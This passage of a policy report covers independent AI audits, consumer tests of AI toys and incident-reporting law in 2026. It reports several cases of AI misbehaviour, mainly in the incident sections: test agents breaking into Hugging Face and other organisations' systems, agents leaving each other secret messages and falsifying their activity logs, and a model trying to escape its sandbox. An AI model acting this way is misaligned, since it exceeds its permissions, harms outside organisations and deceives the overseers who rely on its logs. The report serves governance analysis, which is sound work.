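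Earlier agreements gave METR weaker rights, yet Anthropic removed less. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which reviewed another part of the August report for METR, but it made no redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and says that, with stated exceptions, no company removed anything important to the report's conclusions. Anthropic most likely removed more in the autumn because METR saw far more sensitive material then. Deeper access gives an evaluator a better basis for its conclusions, but it also gives the company more to remove from the published version, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of an evaluator's independence.

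Readers of the November assessment mostly have to rely on METR's judgement. This would be less of a concern if evaluators had settled methods, as financial auditors do. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that they don't, since companies make few standardised safety claims that anyone could verify and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system. Talk of "auditing" may therefore be premature, and if experts still disagree about what the evidence means, more of them need to see it.

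Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the embedded evaluators he proposed to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, it has close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR itself disclosed the ties, including that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR's staff from examining Anthropic.

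METR's published work is decent evidence that these ties have not silenced it. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey (METR, 2026). METR's November review was milder, though it still questioned whether Anthropic's models had stayed below the company's own warning threshold. But Gyges's point about revocable access holds however honest METR's staff are. Anthropic could end METR's access and face little more than bad publicity, whereas a Gujarat plant that refused an audit could lose its water and electricity.

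Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consultancy that is building an evaluation business with Anthropic's help. Losing a client hurts a consultancy more than a nonprofit that takes no fee. Kalkar and colleagues want to bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. American law already places similar limits on financial auditors, because a firm that earns more from consulting than from auditing has a reason to keep the client happy.

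### Illinois audits and other state laws

So far, evaluators have worked at the developers' invitation. Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits, under a law signed in July 2026. From 2028, large frontier developers will need an annual audit covering their assessments of catastrophic risk. Other legislatures have started by deciding who should count as a qualified evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues compare these laws and bills, most of which call such an evaluator an "independent verification organization".

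| Measure | Status | Must developers undergo an audit? | Who approves the auditors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers every year from 2028 | No named body, but auditors must be competent and financially independent |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No, it creates a voluntary pilot | The Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five organisations |
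| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Yes, very large frontier developers every six months | The US Commerce Department |

Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor but does not accredit auditors, so a developer might satisfy the law by hiring a firm that nobody has vetted. California accredits auditors, but they might find no clients because developers don't have to hire them. Connecticut does not require audits, but companies that pass one can use the result to support their case in civil lawsuits. That could encourage audits, but it also gives companies another reason to prefer an auditor who will pass them.

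"Financially independent" will be the hardest phrase in the Illinois law to apply. A strict reading would exclude any auditor that depends on the developer's fees, so someone else would have to pay for the audit. If the phrase only bars auditors from owning shares in the developer or having other business with it, the developer can still choose and pay its auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat.

The Illinois audits also won't cover most AI products, such as a hiring program or a talking toy bear, because they concern catastrophic risks from the largest developers. Kalkar and colleagues think that this focus suits the developers and neglects the organisations that use AI. They would require an independent evaluation based on how a product is used, so the same model might need one for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails.

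### Taking the choice away from the developer

Credit rating agencies are a common example of the risk in letting clients choose who evaluates them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Many securities built on risky mortgages received top ratings and then collapsed in value.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to prevent this. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and decide which auditor examines which company. This resembles the Gujarat experiment, except that the fees would be opt-in. The companies most in need of an audit would presumably be the least likely to join.

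Kalkar and colleagues would require AI companies to pay into a separately governed fund, which would select and pay the evaluator. Another body would decide which evaluators are qualified. Their closest model is the board that has overseen American financial auditors since 2002 and is funded by mandatory fees from public companies. They are wary of voluntary funds. Meta set up a trust with an initial $130 million for the board that reviews its content decisions, and trustees must agree before anyone can end a board member's contract, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

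Their plan also addresses the problem that METR's redactions exposed. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, as would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. The public would get a shorter statement of the overall result, the version tested and the limits of the test. Someone other than the company would then know what the public version left out. An independent arbiter would settle disputes over access, and an evaluator could return a finding of "insufficient evidence", so a company couldn't improve its result by withholding documents.

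Both proposals would give a lot of power to whoever runs the central body. The Federation of American Scientists argues that private auditors should do the testing, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of the president. But its clearinghouse would also be federal, so an administration that wanted a gentle audit could pressure the officials who assign the auditors. A discussion draft in Congress would have CAISSI license the organisations that assess frontier models, although CAISSI has no permanent director and may be moving closer to the White House.

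### Public testers, private testers or both

The main argument for public testers is that a government can do things no other tester can. It can use classified questions about weapons, compel access if the law allows, and order a company to fix the problems found in testing. It can also pay for tests that no company would want to buy.

The main weakness of government testers is staffing. Few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and many of them already work for AI developers or for the evaluators those developers hire. Government pay limits make it hard to compete for them, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a body outside government might avoid both the pay limits and political swings. UK AISI shows that a well-funded public institute can do ambitious technical work, but that work took about eight times CAISI's budget, and a later government could cut the funding.

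Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the fullest case for private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit. They doubt that governments alone will have the expertise, capacity and speed to keep standards high. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security and how it uses unreleased models internally, and would rate how much confidence their conclusions deserve on a four-level scale. Today's best audits reach only the lowest level, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. An auditor at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, though Brundage and colleagues concede that this isn't yet feasible.

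Several of the contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR, so they have a stake in the idea. But they want private auditors to be supervised, to disclose financial ties, and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", working to government-approved standards, could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation.

A mixture of private testing and public oversight looks better than either alone, and the best evidence for it comes from Gujarat. Private auditors took the measurements there, but a public rule made the audits compulsory, the plants no longer controlled who audited them or the auditor's fee, and somebody else checked the work. Assigning auditors at random is particularly useful because it restrains officials as well as companies, since a minister who can't choose the auditor has less opportunity to arrange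 a favorable result. Publishing the outcome of every draw would make tampering easier to spot.

Gujarat had enough auditors to make assigning them by lottery worthwhile, but frontier AI doesn't yet. If only three or four organisations can assess a frontier model, and most of them rely on developers for access or computing power, a lottery will often pick one with ties to the company being audited. Until there are more auditors, a public institute could repeat part of each private audit using its own staff and computers, though CAISSI would struggle to do that on $10 million a year.

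## Testing AI toys and chatbots as consumers buy them

A toy maker can't easily stop a consumer group from buying an AI toy to test, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Testers order the product from an ordinary shop under a private name and set it up as a family would, with a home internet connection and a child's age in the app. They ask a prepared list of questions, hold some much longer conversations, and repeat both. They record the software version and the date, and publish what they find.

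Anonymity matters more when testing an AI toy than when testing a wooden train. A maker that knows who the tester is could send a specially prepared unit. With an AI toy, the maker could also apply stricter filters to the tester's account, because the toy's conversations pass through the maker's servers. An email address at the consumer group's domain would be enough to identify the tester.

### PIRG's tests of AI toys

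PIRG has tested AI toys for its annual toy safety report two years in a row. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys for less than $200 each. One, a $97 robot, couldn't hold an internet connection long enough for a full test. The others were Kumma, a toy bear; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio (unrelated to xAI's model); and Miko 3, a small robot with wheels and a screen. The researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, and also said they had to leave. They asked questions at the start of a conversation and again during conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

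Early in conversations, all three toys tended to dodge questions about mature topics or refer the user to an adult. In longer conversations, the rocket still kept to its limits, and Miko 3 retained so little that it treated each question almost as a new conversation. Kumma, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, did much worse as conversations went on. In one conversation that began with the cartoon Peppa Pig, a researcher mentioned a sexual topic, and the bear discussed it in detail and added explicit ideas of its own. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

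Some failures occurred without any lead-up in the conversation. Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. Miko 3, with the user's age set to five, told them where they were likely to find matches and plastic bags. The rocket told them only where to find plastic bags.

In November 2026, PIRG published tests of seven toys. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), the $120 GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which sellers market for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. The filters on both toys became less reliable as conversations went on. Kumma had improved a great deal and now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

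### What the companies did next

Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reports that the toy maker FoloToy first promised to withdraw only its Kumma bear, then stopped selling all its products and began a company-wide safety audit after OpenAI suspended it in 2025. The bear's later results suggest that this did some good. Alilo similarly told NBC News in December 2025 that it was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review", but PIRG called its fix insufficient after the 2026 test. Parents could not have known which company's promise to believe without that second test.

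OpenAI told PIRG that companies using its models must "keep minors safe". It said it offers them tools to detect harmful content and monitors its services for violations. Murray and colleagues could not determine whether toy makers must use those tools. A supplier also has limited control if customers can switch models. Kumma's owners could choose a different model through a web page, and the bear gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match while running one from Mistral, another AI company, so OpenAI's suspension alone could not have fixed the problem.

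Retailers reacted faster in 2026. By 20 November, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the products that PIRG flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). In its own tests, NBC News coaxed a Contixo plush cat into describing historical atrocities in graphic detail. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Amazon then removed dozens of toys that PIRG and NBC had identified, but that eBay had not done the same.

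Amazon's wider removal of AI toys in December did not distinguish the better toys from the worse ones. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) lists Curio and Miko among the removed brands, though their toys had refused most of PIRG's questions about dangerous objects in 2025. Amazon says that brands must get its approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. The advocacy group Fairplay, which had campaigned for the removals, said it was unclear how that approval would work. If Amazon published its criteria and used tests like PIRG's, makers could return to the site by improving their toys.

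### Faults that a test of the model would miss

In a BBC test, a reporter asked a £75 plush toy sold online in Britain as My Baby Bunny to define the word "sexual". The toy apparently misheard her, replied, "I can't help with killing you," and told her to call the emergency services (Stan, 2026, *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*). A tester who typed the same question into the underlying model would probably have missed this, because the fault seems to lie in the speech recognition.

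PIRG found a similar problem with Miko 3, which sometimes heard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. It then began talking about the game, even with the age set to five. This happened to several researchers, including one who had already trained the robot to recognise his voice.

Other faults come from the hardware, the app or the behavior the maker wants from children. Ropet's robotic pet took photographs unexpectedly, even in a "Minor Mode" that the company says prevents new photographs. Curio's rocket listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on. When a researcher told Miko 3, "I want to play with my friends," it started a nursery-rhyme video. Its screen also suggested paid content to families who had no subscription. The National (2025) reported that the device came with a disclaimer that Miko may share some data with advertising partners.

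Buying the toy also tests whether a parent could find someone to complain to. The BBC couldn't find out who made My Baby Bunny, even after asking the website that sold the toy, people in the industry and possible manufacturers.

### How often do these products fail?

Most of these tests justify a warning but don't give a failure rate, and the same is often true of tests of standalone chatbots. Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026) describes a test with PIRG of five "therapist" characters on Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented personalities. Several encouraged negative attitudes toward medical professionals and gave potentially harmful advice. Five characters are too few to estimate a failure rate for the platform.

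The campaign group ParentsTogether Action (2025) used child accounts on the same platform and logged 173 instances of emotional manipulation and addiction, including characters that claimed to be real people. Interpreting this count requires the total number of messages, because 173 instances would be alarming in 500 messages but much less so in 50,000.

Common Sense Media rated 27% of the replies from three AI toys as unsuitable for children in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). It tested Miko 3, Grem and Bondu with accounts for children aged 6 to 13, using both set questions and free play. In its own poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, and Common Sense Media concluded that the real rate was much higher.

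These two figures can't be compared directly. The 27% is a share of replies in sessions that deliberately included sensitive subjects, whereas the 4% is a share of parents who had noticed a problem. A third of parents weren't sure. In ordinary play, the share of bad replies could be far below 27%, and the share of families affected could be far above 4%.

The precision of the 27% figure depends on how many replies the researchers scored. With 100 independent replies, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 18% to 36%, and with 1,000, from about 24% to 30%. Even those ranges would be too narrow if the replies came from a few conversations, because a toy that fails once in a conversation often fails again. Counting failed conversations is therefore safer than counting failed replies.

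The BBC also tried Grem and found that it suggested talking to an adult when asked sensitive questions, such as how to run away from home. The BBC ran its test ten months after Common Sense Media and asked different questions, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. A reader can't tell whether the toy had improved or the questions were easier.

### A test that another laboratory can repeat

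Murray and colleagues warn that the toys didn't always give the same answer to the same question, and they describe their results as a sample. Two competent laboratories could therefore get different results from the same toy. To find out why, they would need to control or record any other conditions that might have differed between their tests.

| What can vary | What the laboratory should do |
|---|---|
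| The voice | Play the same recordings, including children's voices, from the same distance |
| The model's random choices | Ask each question at least 20 times, each time in a new conversation, and report failures out of the total |
| Memory of earlier chats | Reset the toy or open a new account between runs |
| Settings | Use the defaults and the lowest advertised age, and record any choice of model |
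| Updates | Record the date, time and software versions, and repeat a few questions at the start and end of testing |
| Scoring | Write the marking rules first, and have two people score transcripts without knowing the brand |

Suppose one laboratory gets a bad answer in 6 of 20 runs and another gets one in 2 of 20 runs a month later. If the toy hadn't changed, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 24% of the time, so the second laboratory shouldn't announce an improvement. If the results were 60 of 200 and 20 of 200, chance would very rarely produce such a gap. The gap could come from an update or from differences in how the laboratories ran the test, and they could check by both testing the toy again on the same day.

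Long conversations are harder to repeat, because a good tester's next question depends on the last answer. A laboratory could write a fixed sequence of perhaps 40 questions that moves gradually from a cartoon to a sensitive subject, with a rule for refusals, such as rephrasing once and then moving on. This leaves less room for a tester's ingenuity, so free conversations are still worth having to look for new faults, as long as the laboratory reports their results separately.

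The version number on the toy is not enough to identify what the laboratory tested, because the model runs on a server, and neither Curio nor Miko made clear which model its toy was using. Once a company replaces that model, nobody can buy the toy as it was tested. If the laboratory publishes its recordings and full transcripts, other people can still rescore the original answers.

### The limits of buying and asking

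Testers choose many of their questions to provoke a failure, and makers can fairly object that children don't talk that way. Murray and colleagues didn't test the toys with children, though they consulted experts in developmental psychology about their method. They concede that a child is unlikely to ask about sex the way they did. The objection is much weaker for household dangers, because a four-year-old might well ask where the knives are.

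The product samples are also small. Campaigners found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, priced from $29 to $499, before asking Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys. The seven toys PIRG tested can't represent all of them, particularly the unbranded ones.

Testers who buy a product as consumers also can't see the company's records. Curio told the BBC that child safety guides its product development, but buying and testing a toy doesn't show how many children have had a bad conversation, how many parents complained, or which safeguard failed. A public authority can ask companies for this kind of information. In September 2025, the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report on how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers.

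Terms of service are another obstacle. Owning the bear doesn't give testers a right to the online service that makes it talk, so a company that dislikes a test could close their account. Its terms may also forbid trying to get around safeguards or giving a false age, as an adult posing as a child must. The legal protection that the California report recommended for outside evaluators would help consumer groups as well as people who test frontier models.

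### Where public authorities come in

It is hard to find cases of a public authority buying AI toys and testing what they say. In Britain, an adult from the campaign group Alliance 4 Children posed as a young child and talked to a plush bunny marketed for toddlers. The group says the toy gave sexual responses. The government is now investigating it, according to *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026). The campaigners also found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the country with no evidence of safety testing.

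Authorities already check ordinary toys for physical and chemical hazards. From January through June 2025, the CPSC issued 498 violation notices for toy shipments, 65 of them for too much lead, but it doesn't regard conversation as part of its job. The American and British government institutes that test frontier models have the skills to test conversation, and they have examined Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. But they tested the model rather than a toy, so they would not have found a microphone that picks up a child's words incorrectly.

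A group of British MPs and peers wants shops to stop selling AI toys until independent tests show they are safe. PIRG or the BBC can publish one shocking reply from a toy and let parents judge, but an authority that keeps a toy off the market would need to decide what failure rate is acceptable, how many conversations are enough to measure it, and which updates require a new test.

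## Which incidents must be reported, by whom and how fast

Consumer groups can test a few toys each year but can't monitor every AI product in use, so authorities learn about most failures only if someone tells them. The developer is often the first to know, and lawmakers in Europe and several American states have therefore started requiring AI developers to report certain incidents. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. California officials said that the most serious of these incidents fell outside the state's existing reporting law.

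### The parts of a reporting duty

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a "serious incident". The definition includes "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). If software controlling a city's water supply shut off the pumps for a day, the disruption would clearly be serious, but the provider could argue that it wasn't irreversible because the supply came back.

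The cause may also be unclear, for example if the software gave a bad instruction but an engineer had also ignored an alarm. The Act covers incidents that a system causes "directly or indirectly". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires a report if a causal link is reasonably likely, so the provider can't wait for a complete explanation. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.

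The provider must report a disruption of infrastructure within two days, a death within ten and most other serious incidents within fifteen. These periods start when the provider becomes aware of the incident or, where applicable, when the organisation using the system does. If a water company took a day to tell its software supplier about a disruption, the supplier could have only one day left to report it.

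The first report can be incomplete, as long as a full one follows. The provider also has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This matters particularly for software, because an overnight fix can erase the evidence.

The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must immediately notify the Commission. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to tell the public.

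### Four sets of rules compared

| | AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of the most capable models, if they have signed | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| **Threshold** | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception by a model | Same as California |
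| **First report due** | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| **Who receives it** | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **Applies from** | December 2027 or August 2028 in practice | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

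The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU code, which is voluntary to sign, sets specific deadlines. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the incident remains unresolved, they must send updates at least every four weeks, and they must submit a final report within 60 days of its resolution. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code.

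SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has a narrower reporting threshold than the European rules. Developers must report theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California Assembly analysis describes as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer has to report this only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and took place outside a test designed to provoke it.

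California's reporting form can be very short. The law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires it to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. It doesn't require the model's version. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also file reports, although the emergency office only has to review those from developers.

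New York's reporting deadline is one-fifth as long as California's, but the state has adopted California's definition of a reportable incident. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

### Article 73 and its unfinished guidance

In practice, the Article 73 reporting duty now starts later than 2 August 2026, the date some online copies still show. The duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the July amendment postponed the rules for those systems. The law firm Pinsent Masons had already listed incident reporting among the delayed rules when negotiators reached a provisional deal. The delay probably affects Article 73 even though it is in a separate chapter of the Act from the main high-risk duties, because the reporting duty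 applies to nobody until the law starts classifying systems as high-risk.

The guidance is late too. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template that September and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The proposal for the July amendment, in a Council of the EU document, still listed the guidance as in preparation. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a final version since, so providers have only draft guidance on what "irreversible" means.

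Many EU member states weren't ready to receive reports. Only nine of the 27 had fully designated their authorities by June 2026, according to Forkast.

Even after Article 73 takes effect, some reports will go elsewhere. Makers of AI medical devices will report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, because device law has its own rules for reporting injuries. If a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, it will report incidents to the EU AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

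### What the developers disclosed in 2026

The first public sign of the agent intrusions came from a victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 16 July it announced that an attacker had broken into its systems. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

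On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible and called the event "unprecedented" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own*, 2026). The company had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own past tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in which Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic identified all three incidents by 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic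 managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

On 4 August OpenAI described another break-in, which its testing partner Irregular had found. The same day, UK AISI disclosed the unauthorised actions in its July hacking exercise and worked with the code-sharing site GitHub to notify users whom the models had contacted, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In September Anthropic revealed a fourth case, according to Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026). Later that month the public learned that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website.

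OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reports that their investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the groups didn't examine whether its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. The public therefore knows a good deal about what the models did but much less about what OpenAI knew at the time. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, which might show what the company knew.

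### How the four rules applied to the Hugging Face attack

Article 73 didn't apply because the high-risk rules weren't in force. Even if they had been, a general-purpose model in a developer's own hacking test would not clearly have counted as a high-risk system.

The AI Act's separate reporting duty for general-purpose models came closest to covering the attack. According to Hennis (2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*), OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the EU that it may not have been required to file. Herbosch (2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*) thinks the attack was reportable but that similar ones in the future may not be.

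A future incident could escape the reporting duty. If the unreleased model had been the only one to attack Hugging Face, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report, because that model wasn't yet on the European market. Nobody was hurt, and lawyers could dispute whether a break-in counts as serious harm to property. If the code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches applied, it ran out on 26 July at the latest, five days after OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

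Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. The attack caused no deaths or injuries, so only the law's deception category could have applied, and KQED points out that the law excludes safety tests.

The exclusion may be narrower than that, because it covers tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. The METR report, published after the hearing, found that agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving the developer to evade its monitoring. A developer could still reply that the deception didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and the law provides no scale for judging the increase. But the state could judge this better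 if it had required a report and examined the logs itself.

New York's law wasn't in force either, and it wouldn't have helped much because it uses the same definition. Its 72-hour reporting deadline applies only to incidents that meet that definition.

California requires a company to disclose some data breaches when hackers get into its systems, but a developer whose AI does the hacking has no equivalent duty to tell the public. A newer EU law doesn't quite fill this gap, because it mainly covers the maker of the product under attack. Since 11 September, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and weaknesses that attackers are exploiting in their digital products, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

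### No official count yet

Neither California nor the EU seems to have published how many AI incident reports it has received. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary contains anonymised and combined information, and leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

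A low number in that summary could mean that few incidents occurred, that few met the threshold, or that developers didn't report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It’s unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

Most other countries have no comparable system. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

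### Voluntary databases and flaw reports

Most public records of AI incidents come from volunteers and researchers. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and covers alleged harm or "near harm" to people, property or the environment. It runs a leaderboard to encourage submissions. The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, searches reputable news sources for incidents. Its narrower definition requires actual harm, such as injury, disruption of infrastructure or a violation of rights.

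These collections are useful for finding examples and for seeing that the same kind of failure has happened at several companies, but much less useful for measuring how common failures are. A monitor that reads the news will record more incidents when journalists become more interested in AI, even if products haven't become more dangerous. It will also miss incidents that nobody has made public. Before 27 July, for example, Anthropic's victims could not have told either database about the break-ins, because they didn't know about them.

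Records from different databases are also hard to combine. The OECD has tried to fix this with a common reporting framework of 29 questions, seven of them mandatory. The Commission says that its own approach to serious incidents is meant to align with the framework. If national forms used the same fields, an official in Spain could search for a failure that a hospital in Sweden had already reported.

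Outside researchers often find flaws that haven't hurt anyone yet. For example, a researcher might discover a phrase that bypasses the safety rules of several companies' chatbots. Each company has its own reporting channel, so the researcher has to find every channel and fill in a separate form for each.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting flaws and incidents. Only three let people report anonymously, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, and how and where the user had accessed it, but of these details most forms asked only for the model's name.

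Longpre and colleagues also built a single form that can send the same report to several developers and databases at once. They consulted 49 experts while designing it, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who reported flaws wanted a short form, while those who received the reports wanted more detail, so only six fields are compulsory and extra questions appear only when they are relevant. The form should save researchers a lot of repetition, but it can't make developers respond or fix anything.

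Even companies with good automated monitoring still need reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which 38.3% of the incidents were reported by people rather than automated monitors.

### How low to set the threshold

A low threshold could produce more reports than any office can read, and a serious one could easily get lost among them. In late September Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most had caused no known harm, and some came from company tests meant to make the model misbehave. If California received 20,000 such reports and spent half an hour on each, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about a year for six people.

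A worse problem with a threshold of death or injury is that by the time a developer has to report, the harm that a warning could have prevented has already happened. Near misses can provide that warning, and Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically. No widely used system does this for AI. The legislative findings in *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (AGORA, 2025) describe timely reporting as essential for informing authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks". The definition left out cases where an AI system breaks into a company without permission, which is surely an emerging risk.

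A sensible compromise would be to require an individual report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, even if no one can show harm. That would have covered the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's cases, but not a model that tried to leave a sealed test environment and failed. Developers could report less serious events as totals, along with the number of test runs. Anthropic already publishes some figures like this, such as that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test it couldn't complete any other way. Officials can compare that rate with the next model's, which they couldn't do with separate reports.

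California could collect these totals through an existing channel. Large frontier developers must summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

Companies would have to count incidents in the same way, though. Anthropic counted six test runs as three incidents because four of the runs affected the same organisation. Another developer could reasonably have counted six. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents as an unsolved problem, and it gets harder with a widely used product, where one fault may slightly harm thousands of people.

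California seems likely to widen its rules. A November report from the state's Government Operations Agency recommended more incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) also urges the state to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). The company had opposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

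OpenAI has no standard of its own for reporting misbehaviour, according to Hennis (2026) in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*. Without a suitable legal threshold either, it had little to guide it.

### Secrecy, immunity and publication

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests because companies will probably tell the government more if their competitors and the people suing them can't read it, and because some details would help criminals. Officials can share the reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. Even lawmakers may receive redacted versions, according to CalMatters (2025).

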